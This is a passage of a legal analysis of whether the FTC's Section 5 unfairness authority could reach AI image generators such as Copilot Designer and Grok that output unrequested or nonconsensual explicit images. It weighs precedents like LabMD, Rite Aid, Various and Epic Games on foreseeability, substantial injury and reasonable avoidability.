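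The FTC lost because of its order, which the court vacated. The order required LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, and Tjoflat objected that this "contains no prohibitions". He imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had failed to adopt some measure, x. LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable program doesn't need x, the FTC's expert would disagree, and the judge would have no basis in the order for deciding who was right. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could come back for y and then z, until the court was in effect managing the business.

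The wording came from the FTC's settlements. In its *Order Denying Respondent LabMD, Inc.’s Application for Stay of Final Order*, the FTC defended the wording by pointing out that consent orders had contained identical provisions for more than a decade, citing BJ's as an example. The companies that signed those orders had agreed not to challenge them.

Solove and Hartzog (2018), two privacy scholars, consider the ruling narrow and think the FTC can keep building its data security law case by case. Tjoflat's opinion partly supports them. He wrote that if the FTC had limited its complaint to the installation of LimeWire, it might have obtained a narrow order that a court could easily enforce. By the same logic, the FTC would do better to accuse an AI company of a specific fault, such as offering a video preset with no check for nudity, than to call its safety work as a whole unreasonable.

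### Rite Aid and harm from an AI system's outputs

In the data security cases, the harm came from stolen or exposed information. The FTC's 2023 action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to the problem of unsafe generative AI outputs because an AI system's mistakes caused the harm.

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020, according to NCJA's *FTC Rite Aid barred from using facial recognition after profiling likely shoplifters*. The system compared shoppers' faces with a database of tens of thousands of people the company suspected of committing or planning crimes, and alerted employees to matches. CBS News reported that, according to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees acting on these alerts searched innocent customers, ordered them out of the store, accused them in front of friends and relatives, or reported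 them to the police.

Some of the errors should have been easy to notice. The FTC said the system flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country and matched customers with people enrolled over incidents thousands of miles away. False matches were also more common at stores in mostly Black and Asian communities than at stores in mostly White ones.

The FTC accused Rite Aid of using the system without taking reasonable steps to prevent this harm. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before deploying it, even though a vendor had expressly declined to vouch for its reliability. One vendor had warned that good photographs were essential, but Rite Aid regularly enrolled blurry, badly lit ones, according to the FTC. The FTC (2023) also alleged that after deployment the company had no procedure for tracking how often the system was wrong. Rite Aid eventually got software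 for reporting bad matches and told employees to use it, but did not make sure they did.

Perkins Coie lists severe emotional distress and damage to reputation among the injuries the FTC alleged, along with wrongful arrest and the loss of needed purchases. So the agency was willing to plead emotional harm, but it did so alongside more tangible harms. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* calls the case the FTC's first use of unfairness against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

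In the settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. If the company later uses a comparable biometric system, it must assess the risks beforehand, test the system regularly, and shut the system down if the company cannot control the risks. As with BJ's, no judge ruled on the FTC's reasoning.

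In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit compared two sets of allegations side by side, and the same method works here. The table compares the Rite Aid complaint with what is publicly known about Copilot Designer and Grok.

| FTC's allegation against Rite Aid | Image generators |
| --- | --- |
| Did not test accuracy before deployment | OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 and published the results; how Microsoft tested Copilot Designer is not public |
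| Disregarded a vendor's warning | OpenAI's system card warned that harmless prompts could produce racy images of women |
| Did not track errors after deployment | "Car accident" still produced images of women in revealing clothing months after Jones's first tests |
| Did not enforce its procedure for reporting errors | Jones's reports went to a shared email address without tracking numbers; one woman said X never answered hers |

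Rite Aid's case only partly matches OpenAI's, because OpenAI tested its model and tried to fix the problems it found, while Rite Aid allegedly did neither. But the FTC charged Rite Aid as the deployer of technology it had bought from others. Microsoft was in a similar position with DALL-E 3, and could not count on OpenAI's testing to excuse its own conduct.

### How well the analogy fits

In a data breach, an outside criminal does the immediate damage, but when a model answers a harmless prompt with a nude image, the company's own product does. The chain of causation is shorter than in *Wyndham*, and the company cannot argue that it was itself a victim. The chain was also longer in Rite Aid's case, where false alerts hurt people only when employees acted on them.

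*Wyndham* matters more when a user asks a model for a fake nude image of someone, because the user's role is then like the hacker's. The FTC would have to show that the company could foresee the abuse and made it easier. Andrew Ferguson objected in the Rytr case that a toolmaker should not answer for its customers' misuse. That objection applies to this kind of claim, but it has little force when the user asked for nothing improper.

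A person depicted in a generator's output may also never have dealt with the company that runs it. Wyndham held card numbers its guests had given it, and LabMD held its patients' records, so both companies had taken charge of something that belonged to the people they harmed. Rite Aid is a closer comparison because the people its employees accused had not agreed to the scanning, but they had still entered its stores as customers.

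No customer wants a data breach, so stronger security adds expense and inconvenience but doesn't take away anything people came for. Some adults want an image generator to produce nudity, and many more want harmless pictures that a strict filter might block. The FTC would need to take account of this over-blocking, which has no close equivalent in a case about passwords.

The analogy to data security is weakest on standards. In LabMD, the FTC could describe strong passwords, staff training, intrusion monitoring and limits on access as common industry practice. It also said that it did not demand perfect security and that a breach does not by itself prove a violation, although Alvarez and colleagues thought it was holding LabMD to something close to strict liability (liability without fault). The FTC could likewise say that it does not demand perfect safeguards for models, in which case a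 single explicit image would prove very little. But it would still need a way to tell reasonable safeguards from unreasonable ones.

The nearest equivalents for output safety are voluntary and general. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that also publishes widely used security guidance, issued its *Generative AI Profile*. The profile lists obscene, degrading and abusive content among a dozen risks. It suggests testing and monitoring but does not specify how often a model may produce an unrequested nude or what a filter must catch. Friedrich and colleagues found that the classifiers that would measure compliance disagree widely.

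Without an agreed standard, the FTC could compare a company's safeguards with those the company or its competitors already use. xAI's block on nudity worked in its image generator but not reliably in its video preset, and according to Jones, ChatGPT had better safeguards than Copilot Designer. The FTC used similar evidence when it accused Wyndham of neglecting "readily available" measures.

The data security analogy works best against a company that took no precautions. The Third Circuit stressed that the FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewalls or encryption in important places, rather than weak ones. A generator with no check on its finished images would resemble Wyndham's network. One that uses a respectable classifier but still lets through one explicit image in several thousand would be a borderline case, and the data security precedents offer little help with it.

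### What notice AI companies have had

In May 2023, FTC staff wrote in a blog post that the design of a generative AI tool can be unfair. They advised companies to assess foreseeable uses before release, and to monitor and address actual use afterward. The post mainly concerned chatbots that manipulate people and did not mention sexual images. It may still help show that companies had notice, because the guidebook that counted against Wyndham did not state what Section 5 required.

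The FTC's complaints give AI companies less warning than they gave Wyndham. The CardSystems complaint described almost the same failures as Wyndham's, but no comparable complaint exists for explicit output. The FTC's *Programmatic Advances in the Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2025) lists the agency's AI enforcement milestones up to January 2025, including its bans on Rite Aid's facial recognition and Rytr's review generator, but no case about sexual images. The FTC has since vacated the Rytr order, and an AI company could reasonably argue that this signaled a retreat.

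The Third Circuit accepted a low level of notice partly because applying Section 5 to Wyndham's security did not affect any constitutional right. If a court decided that generated images are protected speech, it might require the FTC to give companies clearer notice of what Section 5 prohibits.

But the companies had direct knowledge of their own products. The Third Circuit thought that after the second break-in, at the latest, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court could find its security inadequate. OpenAI had published its warning about DALL-E 3 two months before Jones took his concerns to Microsoft, and The Verge's report on the "spicy" preset appeared more than four months before Grok began altering strangers' photographs on a large scale. A company with such knowledge would struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen a claim, at least for images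 of real people.

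## Whether the harm counts as substantial injury

Even if a company could foresee that its model would generate explicit images, releasing the model is unfair only if the images cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury. In most unfairness cases the injury is lost money, but an unwanted nude image rarely costs anyone money. It mostly causes shock, shame or fear, and the FTC said in 1980 that it would not ordinarily act on emotional harms.

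### The passage on emotional harm

In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC wrote that substantial injury usually involves money and that "unwarranted health and safety risks" can also qualify. Emotional impact and "other more subjective types of harm", however, "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". For example, the agency would not try to ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers' tastes or social beliefs.

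An AI company would rely heavily on that example. A picture of a woman in lingerie beside a wrecked car offends some people and leaves others indifferent, much like the advertisements the commissioners had in mind.

The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, and the commissioners described one in a footnote. Emotional effects might be a basis for finding a practice unfair in an extreme case "where tangible injury could be clearly demonstrated". This seems to mean that distress can strengthen a case but can't support one alone. The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid fits that reading, since it listed severe distress alongside wrongful arrests. But the commissioners' own comparison to the federal law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors suggests a looser reading, because those calls rarely do more than disturb the debtor's sleep and peace of mind.

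Section 5(n) requires "substantial injury" and does not exclude emotional harm, so a judge who starts from the text could conclude that serious psychological harm is an injury in the ordinary sense of the word. A judge who gives weight to legislative history would probably want something more tangible, because the Senate report on Section 5(n) repeated the FTC's position on emotional harm.

### Ways around the passage

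The FTC could argue that explicit images threaten health or safety. As an example of such a risk, the commissioners cited a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, which had given away sample razor blades in a way that could let small children get them. The example suits cases about children because the problem was how the company distributed a product that adults could use safely. But it is an empirical question whether a nude image harms a child, while the danger of razor blades is undisputed.

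The commissioners did not address whether "health" includes mental health. If an image leaves someone with post-traumatic stress or depression, the FTC could call that a health injury and avoid the passage on emotional impact. The FTC would need clinical evidence, and a skeptical judge might think it had only relabeled an emotional harm.

The agency could also add up small harms. In another footnote, the commissioners accepted that "a small harm to a large number of people" can be substantial. Orkin's seven-dollar increases, for example, brought the company more than $7.5 million, according to Beales.

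Adding up small harms is less promising for unwelcome images. Every customer who pays seven dollars loses money, but if an adult's momentary disgust isn't a legal injury, it doesn't become one when a million people feel it. The FTC could count lost time instead, but the total would be small. Even if Grok Imagine had produced 3,400 unrequested explicit images in its first days and each had wasted a minute, users would have lost only about 57 hours.

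The most promising approach comes from later cases, in which the FTC treated certain invasions of privacy and risks to children as substantial injuries even when nobody had lost money.

### Explicit material forced on viewers

Some of the FTC's early internet cases closely resemble unrequested explicit output. In 1999 it sued Carlos Pereira and others who had copied as many as 25 million web pages and inserted a hidden command into the copies. People who searched for "child car seats" or "Oklahoma tornadoes" clicked on what looked like an ordinary result and landed on a pornographic site. The site disabled the browser's "back" and "close" buttons, so trying to leave only brought up more pornography. The FTC called the two tricks pagejacking and mousetrapping.

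At its press conference, the FTC asked the audience to imagine a parent walking in on a child caught in the trap. The court papers explain less about why this was a legal injury. The FTC's *Temporary Restraining Order* (1999) records good cause to believe that the defendants had violated Section 5, but it doesn't identify the injury or distinguish unfairness from deception.

In 2001 the FTC sued John Zuccarini, who had registered more than 5,500 web addresses that resembled popular ones, including 15 variations on Cartoon Network's. A person who mistyped an address could face a stream of windows advertising gambling, psychics and pornography. The agency reported that 29 windows opened when an investigator entered one of the addresses, and closing them opened more.

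In the *Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, a federal judge in Philadelphia found that redirecting people and then obstructing their exit was "likely to cause substantial injury". The findings do not mention pornography. Beales described the injury as lost time and work, because people had to either spend up to twenty minutes closing windows or turn off the computer and lose what they had been doing. He added that showing someone an unsolicited advertising site is not unfair in itself.

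Timothy Muris, the FTC's chairman at the time, also mentioned the risk that employees who landed on explicit sites at work would violate company policy without meaning to. Someone who uses an image generator to illustrate a presentation could make a similar complaint.

A lesser-known case against Various, the company behind the dating site AdultFriendFinder, is closer still. People who searched for "flowers", "travel" or "vacations" got pop-up advertisements with graphic photographs of sex. The FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2007) has a single count, for unfairness. The agency alleged that forcing people, including minors, to view this material "creates a risk of substantial consumer injury", but it didn't specify the kind of injury.

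Many of the pop-ups came from software that people had often installed unknowingly, so the FTC may have been thinking partly of interference with their computers. But unlike Zuccarini's windows, these closed with one click, so they took up very little of people's time. The FTC probably considered the exposure itself harmful, at least with children among the viewers. The FTC (2007) approved the case 5–0.

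An AI company could reply that Various settled without admitting liability, so no court examined the FTC's theory. The photographs were also far more graphic than most known AI examples. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Order for Permanent Injunction as to Defendant Various, Inc* (2007) takes its definition of "sexually explicit" from a federal criminal statute that covers real or simulated sex acts and the lascivious display of genitals. Copilot Designer's image of a woman kneeling in her underwear would probably fall outside that definition.

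### Intimate images of real people

The FTC has usually been more specific about the injury when the images show real people. DesignerWare's software for computer rental stores had a "Detective Mode" that could record keystrokes, capture the screen and take webcam pictures. According to the FTC, the highest setting took a picture every two minutes while the computer was on. The images showed children, partly undressed people and couples having sex. Dark Reading's *FTC Wrist-Slaps PC Rental Firms For Spying* reported that the software was on 420,000 computers as of August 2011, though stores did not turn on Detective Mode on all of them.

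The FTC charged in 2012 that gathering this information and disclosing it to the stores was unfair. In its complaint, it described the intrusion into people's homes as an actual harm and alleged that sharing the images could spoil their peaceful enjoyment of their homes. This comes close to treating an invasion of privacy as a substantial injury in itself. But DesignerWare had also collected passwords and bank statements, so the case did not depend on the images.

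In a 2015 case, the FTC alleged that Craig Brittain acted unfairly by posting nude photographs of people on his website without their consent. The site showed more than 1,000 people, mostly women, with their names, towns and links to their Facebook profiles. Brittain got some of the photographs by posing as a woman online, and he advertised services that would remove them for $200 to $500. Women who asked him to take their pictures down had cited damage to their careers and reputations and unwelcome contact from strangers.

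In 2018 the FTC and Nevada brought a similar case against EMP Media, which ran the site MyEx. *FTC and Nevada Seek to Halt Revenge Porn Site* reports that the site had about 12,620 entries by December 2017. The alleged injuries were tangible and included fees paid to the site's operators, lost jobs and threatening messages.

In the most recent case, the FTC and the state of Utah accused Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, of distributing tens of thousands of videos and photographs of child sexual abuse and nonconsensual sex (*Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief*, 2025). Some came from GirlsDoPorn, a studio that had persuaded women to take part by promising that the videos would stay private. Aylo received more than two dozen removal requests from these women, and usually took down the video each woman complained about but left the studio's other videos online.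 An Aylo employee testified that each moderation mistake of this kind was "revictimizing" the person shown.

The FTC's unfairness count does not identify the injury, but Utah's count under state law does. Utah alleged that Aylo had injured the people in the material and that viewing it is likely to cause "trauma, emotional distress, stigma, and/or embarrassment". It added that possessing images of child abuse exposes viewers to criminal and civil liability. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak said that Aylo had "inflicted grave harm on children and nonconsenting adults", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pornhub to pay $5 million, implement new safeguards in child-exploitation case*.

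Section 5(n) requires injury "to consumers". The FTC has never accepted that this covers only people who use a company's product, though a company might argue that it excludes a depicted person who never did. In a case against Brian Westby, who sent pornographic spam under other people's email addresses, the FTC alleged injury to the owners of those addresses, who had no dealings with him. Beales counted their damaged reputations as part of the injury, along with the hours they spent deleting angry replies and returned mail.

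The best judicial support comes from *FTC v. Accusearch* (2007), in which a website had sold people's telephone records without their consent. Accusearch contested the case, and a federal judge in Wyoming ruled for the FTC, finding that the sales had caused real and substantial emotional harm to people who were not Accusearch's customers. The federal appeals court in Denver upheld the ruling in 2009. A court could still treat a fabricated picture differently, because phone records can help a stalker find someone. But the case shows that the passage on emotional harm has not stopped every judge from counting such harm as substantial.

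### Default settings and minors

The FTC's 2022 case against Epic Games concerned harm that came through the settings of its game Fortnite. The game matched children and teenagers with strangers and had voice and text chat on by default. The FTC alleged that this was unfair because strangers had bullied, threatened and harassed young players and exposed them to traumatizing subjects such as suicide. Epic's employees had urged the company to change the default.

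The injury the FTC alleged against Epic was largely psychological, and the agency did not claim that each child had lost money. The case therefore supports treating a child's exposure to explicit images as substantial injury. The harm is easier to attribute to an image generator than to Fortnite, because the generator itself produces the harmful material, whereas in Fortnite it came from other players. But the FTC had a stronger claim of injury against Epic, because threats from a stranger can lead to physical danger and a picture usually does not.

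### How much authority the cases carry

Except for *Accusearch*, these cases ended in settlements or default judgments. In a default judgment, the court generally accepts the facts in the complaint because the defendant never answered it.

| Case | Main injury alleged | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pereira, 1999 | Diversion to pornography and loss of control of the browser | Default judgments against two defendants and a settlement with another; Pereira evaded the authorities |
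| Zuccarini, 2001 | Diversion and lost time | Default judgment for $1,897,166 |
| Various, 2007 | Unspecified injury from unsolicited explicit advertisements | Settlement |
| DesignerWare, 2012 | Invasion of privacy at home, exposure of private data | Settlement |
| Brittain, 2015 | Damage to careers and reputations, contact from strangers | Settlement |
| EMP Media, 2018 | Fees, lost jobs, threats and harassment | Settlement with one defendant; default judgment against others |
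| Epic Games, 2022 | Bullying, threats and psychological trauma among minors | Settlement |
| Aylo, 2025 | Unspecified in the FTC's count; trauma, stigma and legal risk in Utah's | Settlement |

The cases were brought under administrations of both parties and are good evidence of what the FTC considers an injury. An AI company with the money to litigate would be the first defendant to make the agency prove that explicit images cause substantial injury.

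### Evidence of psychological harm

To prove substantial injury, the FTC would need evidence about the people affected. In *Revenge Porn and Mental Health*, Samantha Bates (2017) interviewed 18 women whose intimate images had been shared without their consent. They described post-traumatic stress, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. Interviews like these show how severe the harm can be, but they can't establish how common it is, because the most badly affected people may also be the most willing to take part.

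A larger survey fills part of that gap. Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba (2017) questioned 3,044 American adults online for the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group that campaigns against image-based abuse. About one in eight said someone had shared, or threatened to share, a sexual image of them without consent. Victims reported worse mental health and more physical symptoms than other respondents. Because the survey measured everything at one time, it doesn't show whether the image abuse harmed victims' health, whether people in poor health were more likely to become victims, or whether an abusive relationship led to both the image abuse and the poor health.

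Both studies dealt mainly with real photographs, and there is less research on generated images. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People*, the child safety nonprofit Thorn (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. About 6% reported that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 84% of all respondents thought these images harm the person shown. The 84% figure measures opinion, which is weaker evidence of harm than a clinical assessment.

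A convincing fake nude can make someone lose a job before anyone checks whether it is real, and a fake can be used to harass someone even when viewers know it is fake. Strangers sexualized the women whose photographs Grok altered in public replies, even though everybody in the thread could see that Grok had made the pictures. A company could argue that a fake nude reveals nothing true about anyone and that viewers who know it is fake will think no less of the person, which has some force for images with an obvious AI label.

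*The Exposure of Youth to Unwanted Sexual Material on the Internet* (Mitchell, Finkelhor and Wolak, 2003), a study from the period of the Pereira case, surveyed a national sample of 1,501 young people aged 10 to 17. In the previous year, a quarter had come across sexual pictures they didn't want to see. Most of them had no negative reaction, but about a quarter of those exposed, or around 6% of the whole sample, were very or extremely upset.

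A company could argue that most of the young people weren't bothered, and that the survey measured how they felt about an incident, not whether the incident did lasting damage. The FTC could respond that if a popular product upset 6% of its young users, that would be a great many children, and that the survey left out those under 10. Researchers can't ethically show children pornography in an experiment, so courts will have to rely on surveys and clinical experience.

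### The case for a strict reading

Beales makes the best case for holding the FTC to tangible harm. He calls substantial injury "an objective test" and writes that the agency should not intervene when the existence of the injury is in dispute. If the commissioners could act on distress alone, they could ban whatever they or their supporters found upsetting, which was roughly the complaint against the FTC in the 1970s. Companies would also struggle to predict their legal duties, because people react differently to the same picture.

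The worry is greater for AI models than for most products because models produce text and images on every subject. A model's answers about religion or abortion distress some of its users every day. An agency that could treat that distress as substantial injury would have considerable influence over what models may output. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to police the ideological slant of model outputs, though on a theory of deception.

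These are good reasons to require objective evidence, but they don't justify ignoring psychological harm altogether. The commissioners can verify a diagnosis, a therapist's bill, a lost job or a move to escape harassment without relying on their own distaste for the picture. Even Beales accepted damage to reputation as a harm in Westby's case, though that case also involved economic losses.

Public policy can also serve as supporting evidence. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish certain nonconsensual intimate images, including generated ones. For a generated image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. Congress thus recognized psychological harm as real, though it did not assume that every generated image causes it. No comparable law treats an adult's glimpse of an unwanted nude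 as an injury, so the strict reading is more convincing in that case.

### Ranking the four situations

The evidence of injury is strongest when a user asks a model to undress a real person and the image spreads. The person depicted can suffer the same harm that the FTC alleged in its cases against Brittain and EMP Media, and Grok's public replies spread the images immediately. If the person is a child, few judges would doubt that the injury is substantial. The user's role in making the image doesn't reduce the injury, though it complicates other parts of the case.

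The next case is a child who sees explicit output without requesting it. The FTC alleged substantial injury from similar exposure in the Various case, and the Epic case supports a claim based on psychological harm to minors. The claim would be strongest for young children, graphic images or repeated exposure, and weaker for a 17-year-old who once saw a woman in lingerie.

When a model produces an undressed image of a real person that the user didn't ask for, the injury depends on what the user does with it. If the user posts it, the person depicted is in the same position as someone whose picture a user deliberately altered, but if the user deletes it, that person may never learn it existed. The FTC could point out that DesignerWare's victims didn't know their webcams were photographing them either, but those pictures showed their real bodies and homes. A fake image that only one person ever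 sees is a much weaker basis for finding substantial injury, though the risk that some users will share such images may be enough if the model produces them often.

The weakest case is a single adult who sees an unwanted image, because that harm is closest to the offense to taste that the FTC excluded from the unfairness test in 1980. The FTC would have a stronger case if it found adults who suffered a further consequence, such as discipline at work. An adult whose harmless prompt returns a sexual image of someone who looks under 18 might also have a claim, since Utah counted legal risk among the injuries to Aylo's viewers. But criminal liability for possessing such images generally requires knowledge, so a user who deletes the image immediately has little reason to fear prosecution.

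## Whether people could reasonably avoid the harm

A company whose model causes substantial injury can still win by showing that the people it hurt could reasonably have avoided the harm. This second part of the unfairness test does not require people to take extreme precautions. The FTC noted in its 1980 policy statement that people could in theory hire experts to test every product in advance, but that this might be too expensive to be practical.

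### How courts apply the test

Later courts have relied on the Eleventh Circuit's *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), which upheld the FTC's order against the pest control company for raising fees it had promised to keep fixed. Under *Orkin*, consumers can avoid an injury in advance if they have "reason to anticipate the impending harm and the means to avoid it". They can also limit the damage afterward if they know how.

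Orkin's customers could do neither. Nothing in their contracts suggested that the fee might rise. Orkin reversed the increase for some customers who complained, but it didn't tell the others that complaining would help. The company also argued that customers could have moved to competitors, some of which swore they would have honored the old fee. But the court found no evidence that any competitor would have kept the fee fixed permanently, and sample contracts attached to two of the sworn statements allowed increases after five or six years. The FTC had also considered the difficulty of finding a reliable replacement.

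In a footnote, the Eleventh Circuit quoted the FTC's explanation in International Harvester, the tractor case, that avoiding a danger depends on whether people know the physical steps and also on "whether they understand the necessity of actually taking those steps". Any farmer can leave a fuel cap closed, but one who doesn't know about the fire risk has little reason to. Similarly, most ways of avoiding an explicit image are easy only for someone who already knows about the problem.

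The consumer lost in the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. HSBC Bank Nevada* (2012). Gary Davis applied online for a Best Buy credit card and then learned that it had a $59 annual fee. The newspaper advertisement hadn't mentioned the fee, though it said "other restrictions may apply". Davis had ticked a box to accept the terms in a scrolling window, without reading down to the part that disclosed the fee. The court held that he could have avoided the fee by reading the terms and abandoning the application. He could also have gotten a full refund by closing the unused card within 90 days. Davis had refused to close it because that would hurt his credit score, but the court said that a remedy need not be "convenient or costless" if it is reasonably possible.

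Tushnet (2012), writing on a legal blog, disagreed with most of this reasoning about the advertisement. She wrote that "other restrictions" would suggest to her that the bank might turn some applicants down, which is no reason to look for a fee.

The FTC had more success against Amazon, which it sued in 2014 for billing parents for purchases that children made in games. Some games invited children to acquire pretend goods, such as a "boatload of doughnuts", and charged real money for them. In 2016 federal judge John Coughenour ruled that the billing was unfair. Mondaq's *Amazon Found Liable for Billing Parents for Children's Unauthorized In-App Charges* notes that he rejected Amazon's arguments that parents could have avoided the harm by using parental controls beforehand or seeking refunds afterward.

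Coughenour reasoned that most customers didn't know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and had no reason to expect charges from apps labeled "FREE". The FTC highlights his criticism of Amazon's disclosure, a link in small type that didn't look like a link. Amazon gave many refunds, but its stated policy was that it gave none, so customers could reasonably not know they could get one, according to Proskauer's *FTC Prevails in Action Against Amazon for Unlawfully Billing Parents* (2016). Coughenour also counted the time parents spent seeking refunds as a further injury.

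*Davis* binds federal trial courts in California and Washington, where OpenAI and Microsoft have their headquarters, while the Amazon ruling is only persuasive. The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile. Davis had to accept a document that disclosed the fee, and he could have recovered the full amount. Amazon's customers had no such clear notice, and the label on the app suggested there would be no charge.

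### First exposure and repeat exposure

Someone who types "car accident" expects a wrecked car and has no reason to anticipate a woman in her underwear. Once the picture appears, it is too late to avoid seeing it. Under the *Orkin* test, a first-time user has a good claim that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm.

A company might answer that news coverage of Copilot Designer and Grok has warned the public about the risk. This argument poses a problem for the FTC, which would want to use the same coverage to prove that the company could have foreseen the harm. But companies know far more about their products than users do. OpenAI disclosed the tendency toward racy images in a technical document that few casual users would read. Coughenour likewise criticized Amazon for assuming that its customers were already familiar with in-app purchases.

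Repeat users have a weaker argument that they couldn't reasonably avoid the harm. A person who has received several lingerie pictures from the same prompt has reason to expect another and can stop using that prompt. After *Davis*, the inconvenience of stopping wouldn't be enough to make the harm unavoidable. A harder case is a user who had one bad experience with "car accident" and then types "secretary". This user knows that the generator sometimes fails, but not which words will make it fail. A judge could still decide that the user accepted a known risk, and that conclusion would be more convincing the more incidents the user had seen.

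The FTC's case would not fail if it could not count injuries to repeat users, because it would be challenging the model's release to the public, and every user starts as a first-time user. But the FTC would have fewer injuries to count, which could matter a great deal in a case about adults, where each injury is already slight.

### Warnings and terms of service

A company would probably cite *Davis* to defend its terms of service. It could state in them that outputs may be offensive, make every user tick a box, and argue that anyone who objects can use another service. But the vague disclaimer in *Davis* led to a document that disclosed the fee. A warning about offensive outputs is much less useful if the terms never mention that ordinary prompts can produce nudity.

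A specific notice next to the prompt box would be better evidence of an informed choice. If Microsoft had put the kind of warning Shane Jones wanted on Copilot Designer, adults who saw it would have had a weaker claim. The notice's placement matters too. In his earlier ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (W.D. Wash. 2014), Coughenour observed that customers had to scroll down to find the notice about in-app purchases, which he thought left a factual question about how well informed they were.

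That ruling also suggests that terms of service may not be enough to get a case dismissed early. Coughenour refused to consider Amazon's terms on its motion to dismiss because the FTC's complaint did not rely on them. The judges in *Davis* considered the bank's documents at that stage, but only because Davis had described them at length in his complaint.

The weight a clear warning should have depends partly on one's view of unfairness law. On the older view, which centers on consumer choice, an adult who reads an honest warning and continues has little basis for complaint. Herrine describes many Biden-era regulators as dissatisfied with reliance on notice and consent, particularly for large technology companies. Section 5(n) requires courts to consider avoidability whichever view they prefer, so a clear and specific warning would probably defeat many claims by adult users, but it would not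 help people who never see it avoid the harm.

### Safe modes and adult modes

A safe mode that is off by default is a weak defense. To benefit from it, users would have to know that it exists and that they need it even for an innocent prompt. In its case against Epic Games, the FTC similarly treated risky default settings as the company's responsibility.

A user who turns off a safe mode that works well and is on by default has made a real choice. But if a harmless prompt produces an explicit image while the safe mode is on, the user has already taken the precaution the company offered. Grok's Kids Mode, which let sexualized images through in Common Sense Media's tests, may have failed some families in this way.

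An opt-in adult mode is a strong defense against claims by the adults who select it, but not against claims by the people depicted in the images, who made no such choice. The name "spicy" gives users reason to expect sexual content, and they can avoid it by choosing another preset. Some of the allegations against xAI help it on this point, because the more openly a company advertises nudity, the harder it is for a customer who chose the adult mode to claim surprise. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports on suits by two state attorneys general, and the Washington State Attorney General has publicized a complaint by several states that xAI marketed Grok's permissiveness as a selling point.

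Even users choose only what the company led them to expect. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a January 2026 post in which Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film, but not of real ones. A user who relied on that description and received a nude image of a real person would have gotten something they did not agree to. The post came five months after The Verge's test of "spicy", so it can't show what that reporter expected, but xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people at the time of the test.

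### Rewording, switching and deleting

People who request an image of a wrecked car don't add "no people" or "fully clothed" unless they have learned that the model may otherwise produce nudity. A company could argue that users can avoid nudity by writing better prompts, but rewording may not work reliably because each image is partly random and some services rewrite the prompt before the model receives it.

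Users of image generators can switch to a rival more easily than Orkin's customers could, because many generators are free and switching takes minutes. But without figures on how often each generator responds to harmless prompts with nudity, users have little basis for judging which is safer. The 1980 statement covers this problem by including sellers who "withhold or fail to generate critical price or performance data" among those who obstruct free choice. A company that had never measured its own failure rate would therefore have difficulty blaming customers for not comparing products.

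Microsoft could cite Jones's remark that ChatGPT users avoided many of the images that Copilot Designer produced. That would show that a better product existed, but not that ordinary users could have known this. In *Orkin*, the company's argument about competitors failed because it had no evidence that they offered customers a real alternative.

Deleting the image removes the file, but the user has already seen it. Davis, by contrast, could have undone his whole loss by closing the account. In the 2014 Amazon ruling, the Western District of Washington held that a refund does not rule out an unfairness claim, citing the Ninth Circuit's view in *Neovi* that even consumers who got their money back had suffered harm they could not fully repair. A child's fright at an explicit image is harder to reverse than a credit card charge. If an adult deletes a picture and forgets it, the company has a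 good defense, but mainly because the injury was not substantial.

### Children and parental controls

Courts are unlikely to expect young children to protect themselves. The 1980 statement treats undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers" as an obstacle to free choice, such as when fake cures are promoted to seriously ill cancer patients. In *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 case that Wald describes, the Supreme Court let the FTC stop a manufacturer from selling candy in a way that tempted children to gamble, even though the manufacturer had deceived nobody. In a case about a child, the dispute would therefore mostly be about what the parents could have done.

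Amazon argued that children had authority to make purchases on their parents' accounts. Judge Coughenour was "not inclined" to accept this without better legal support, even though a child could dismiss the first purchase notice by tapping "Get Item". By the same reasoning, a child who clicks through a warning or enters a false birth year has not made an informed choice for the parent.

What a parent should have anticipated depends on how the company presented the product. Microsoft rated its Android app "E for Everyone", which gave parents little reason to expect nudity, just as the label "FREE" gave Amazon's customers little reason to expect a bill. A cautious parent who tried Good Rudi, Grok's companion for minors, for a few minutes could still have missed a problem that appeared in long conversations.

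Parental controls are a better defense if they work and the company offers them prominently when a family sets up the account. A parent who ignores such a control, or who lets a young child use a product clearly meant for adults, could reasonably have avoided the harm. But while a bill alerted Amazon's customers to the charges, a child who sees an explicit image may not mention it, and a parent who doesn't know about the first image can't prevent the next one. Repeated exposure is therefore harder to avoid for children than for adults.

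### Whether depicted persons are consumers

People depicted in an output can't protect themselves by refusing to use the product. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* describes Grok users taking ordinary pictures of women and children from the internet, so some of the people pictured may never have had a Grok or X account.

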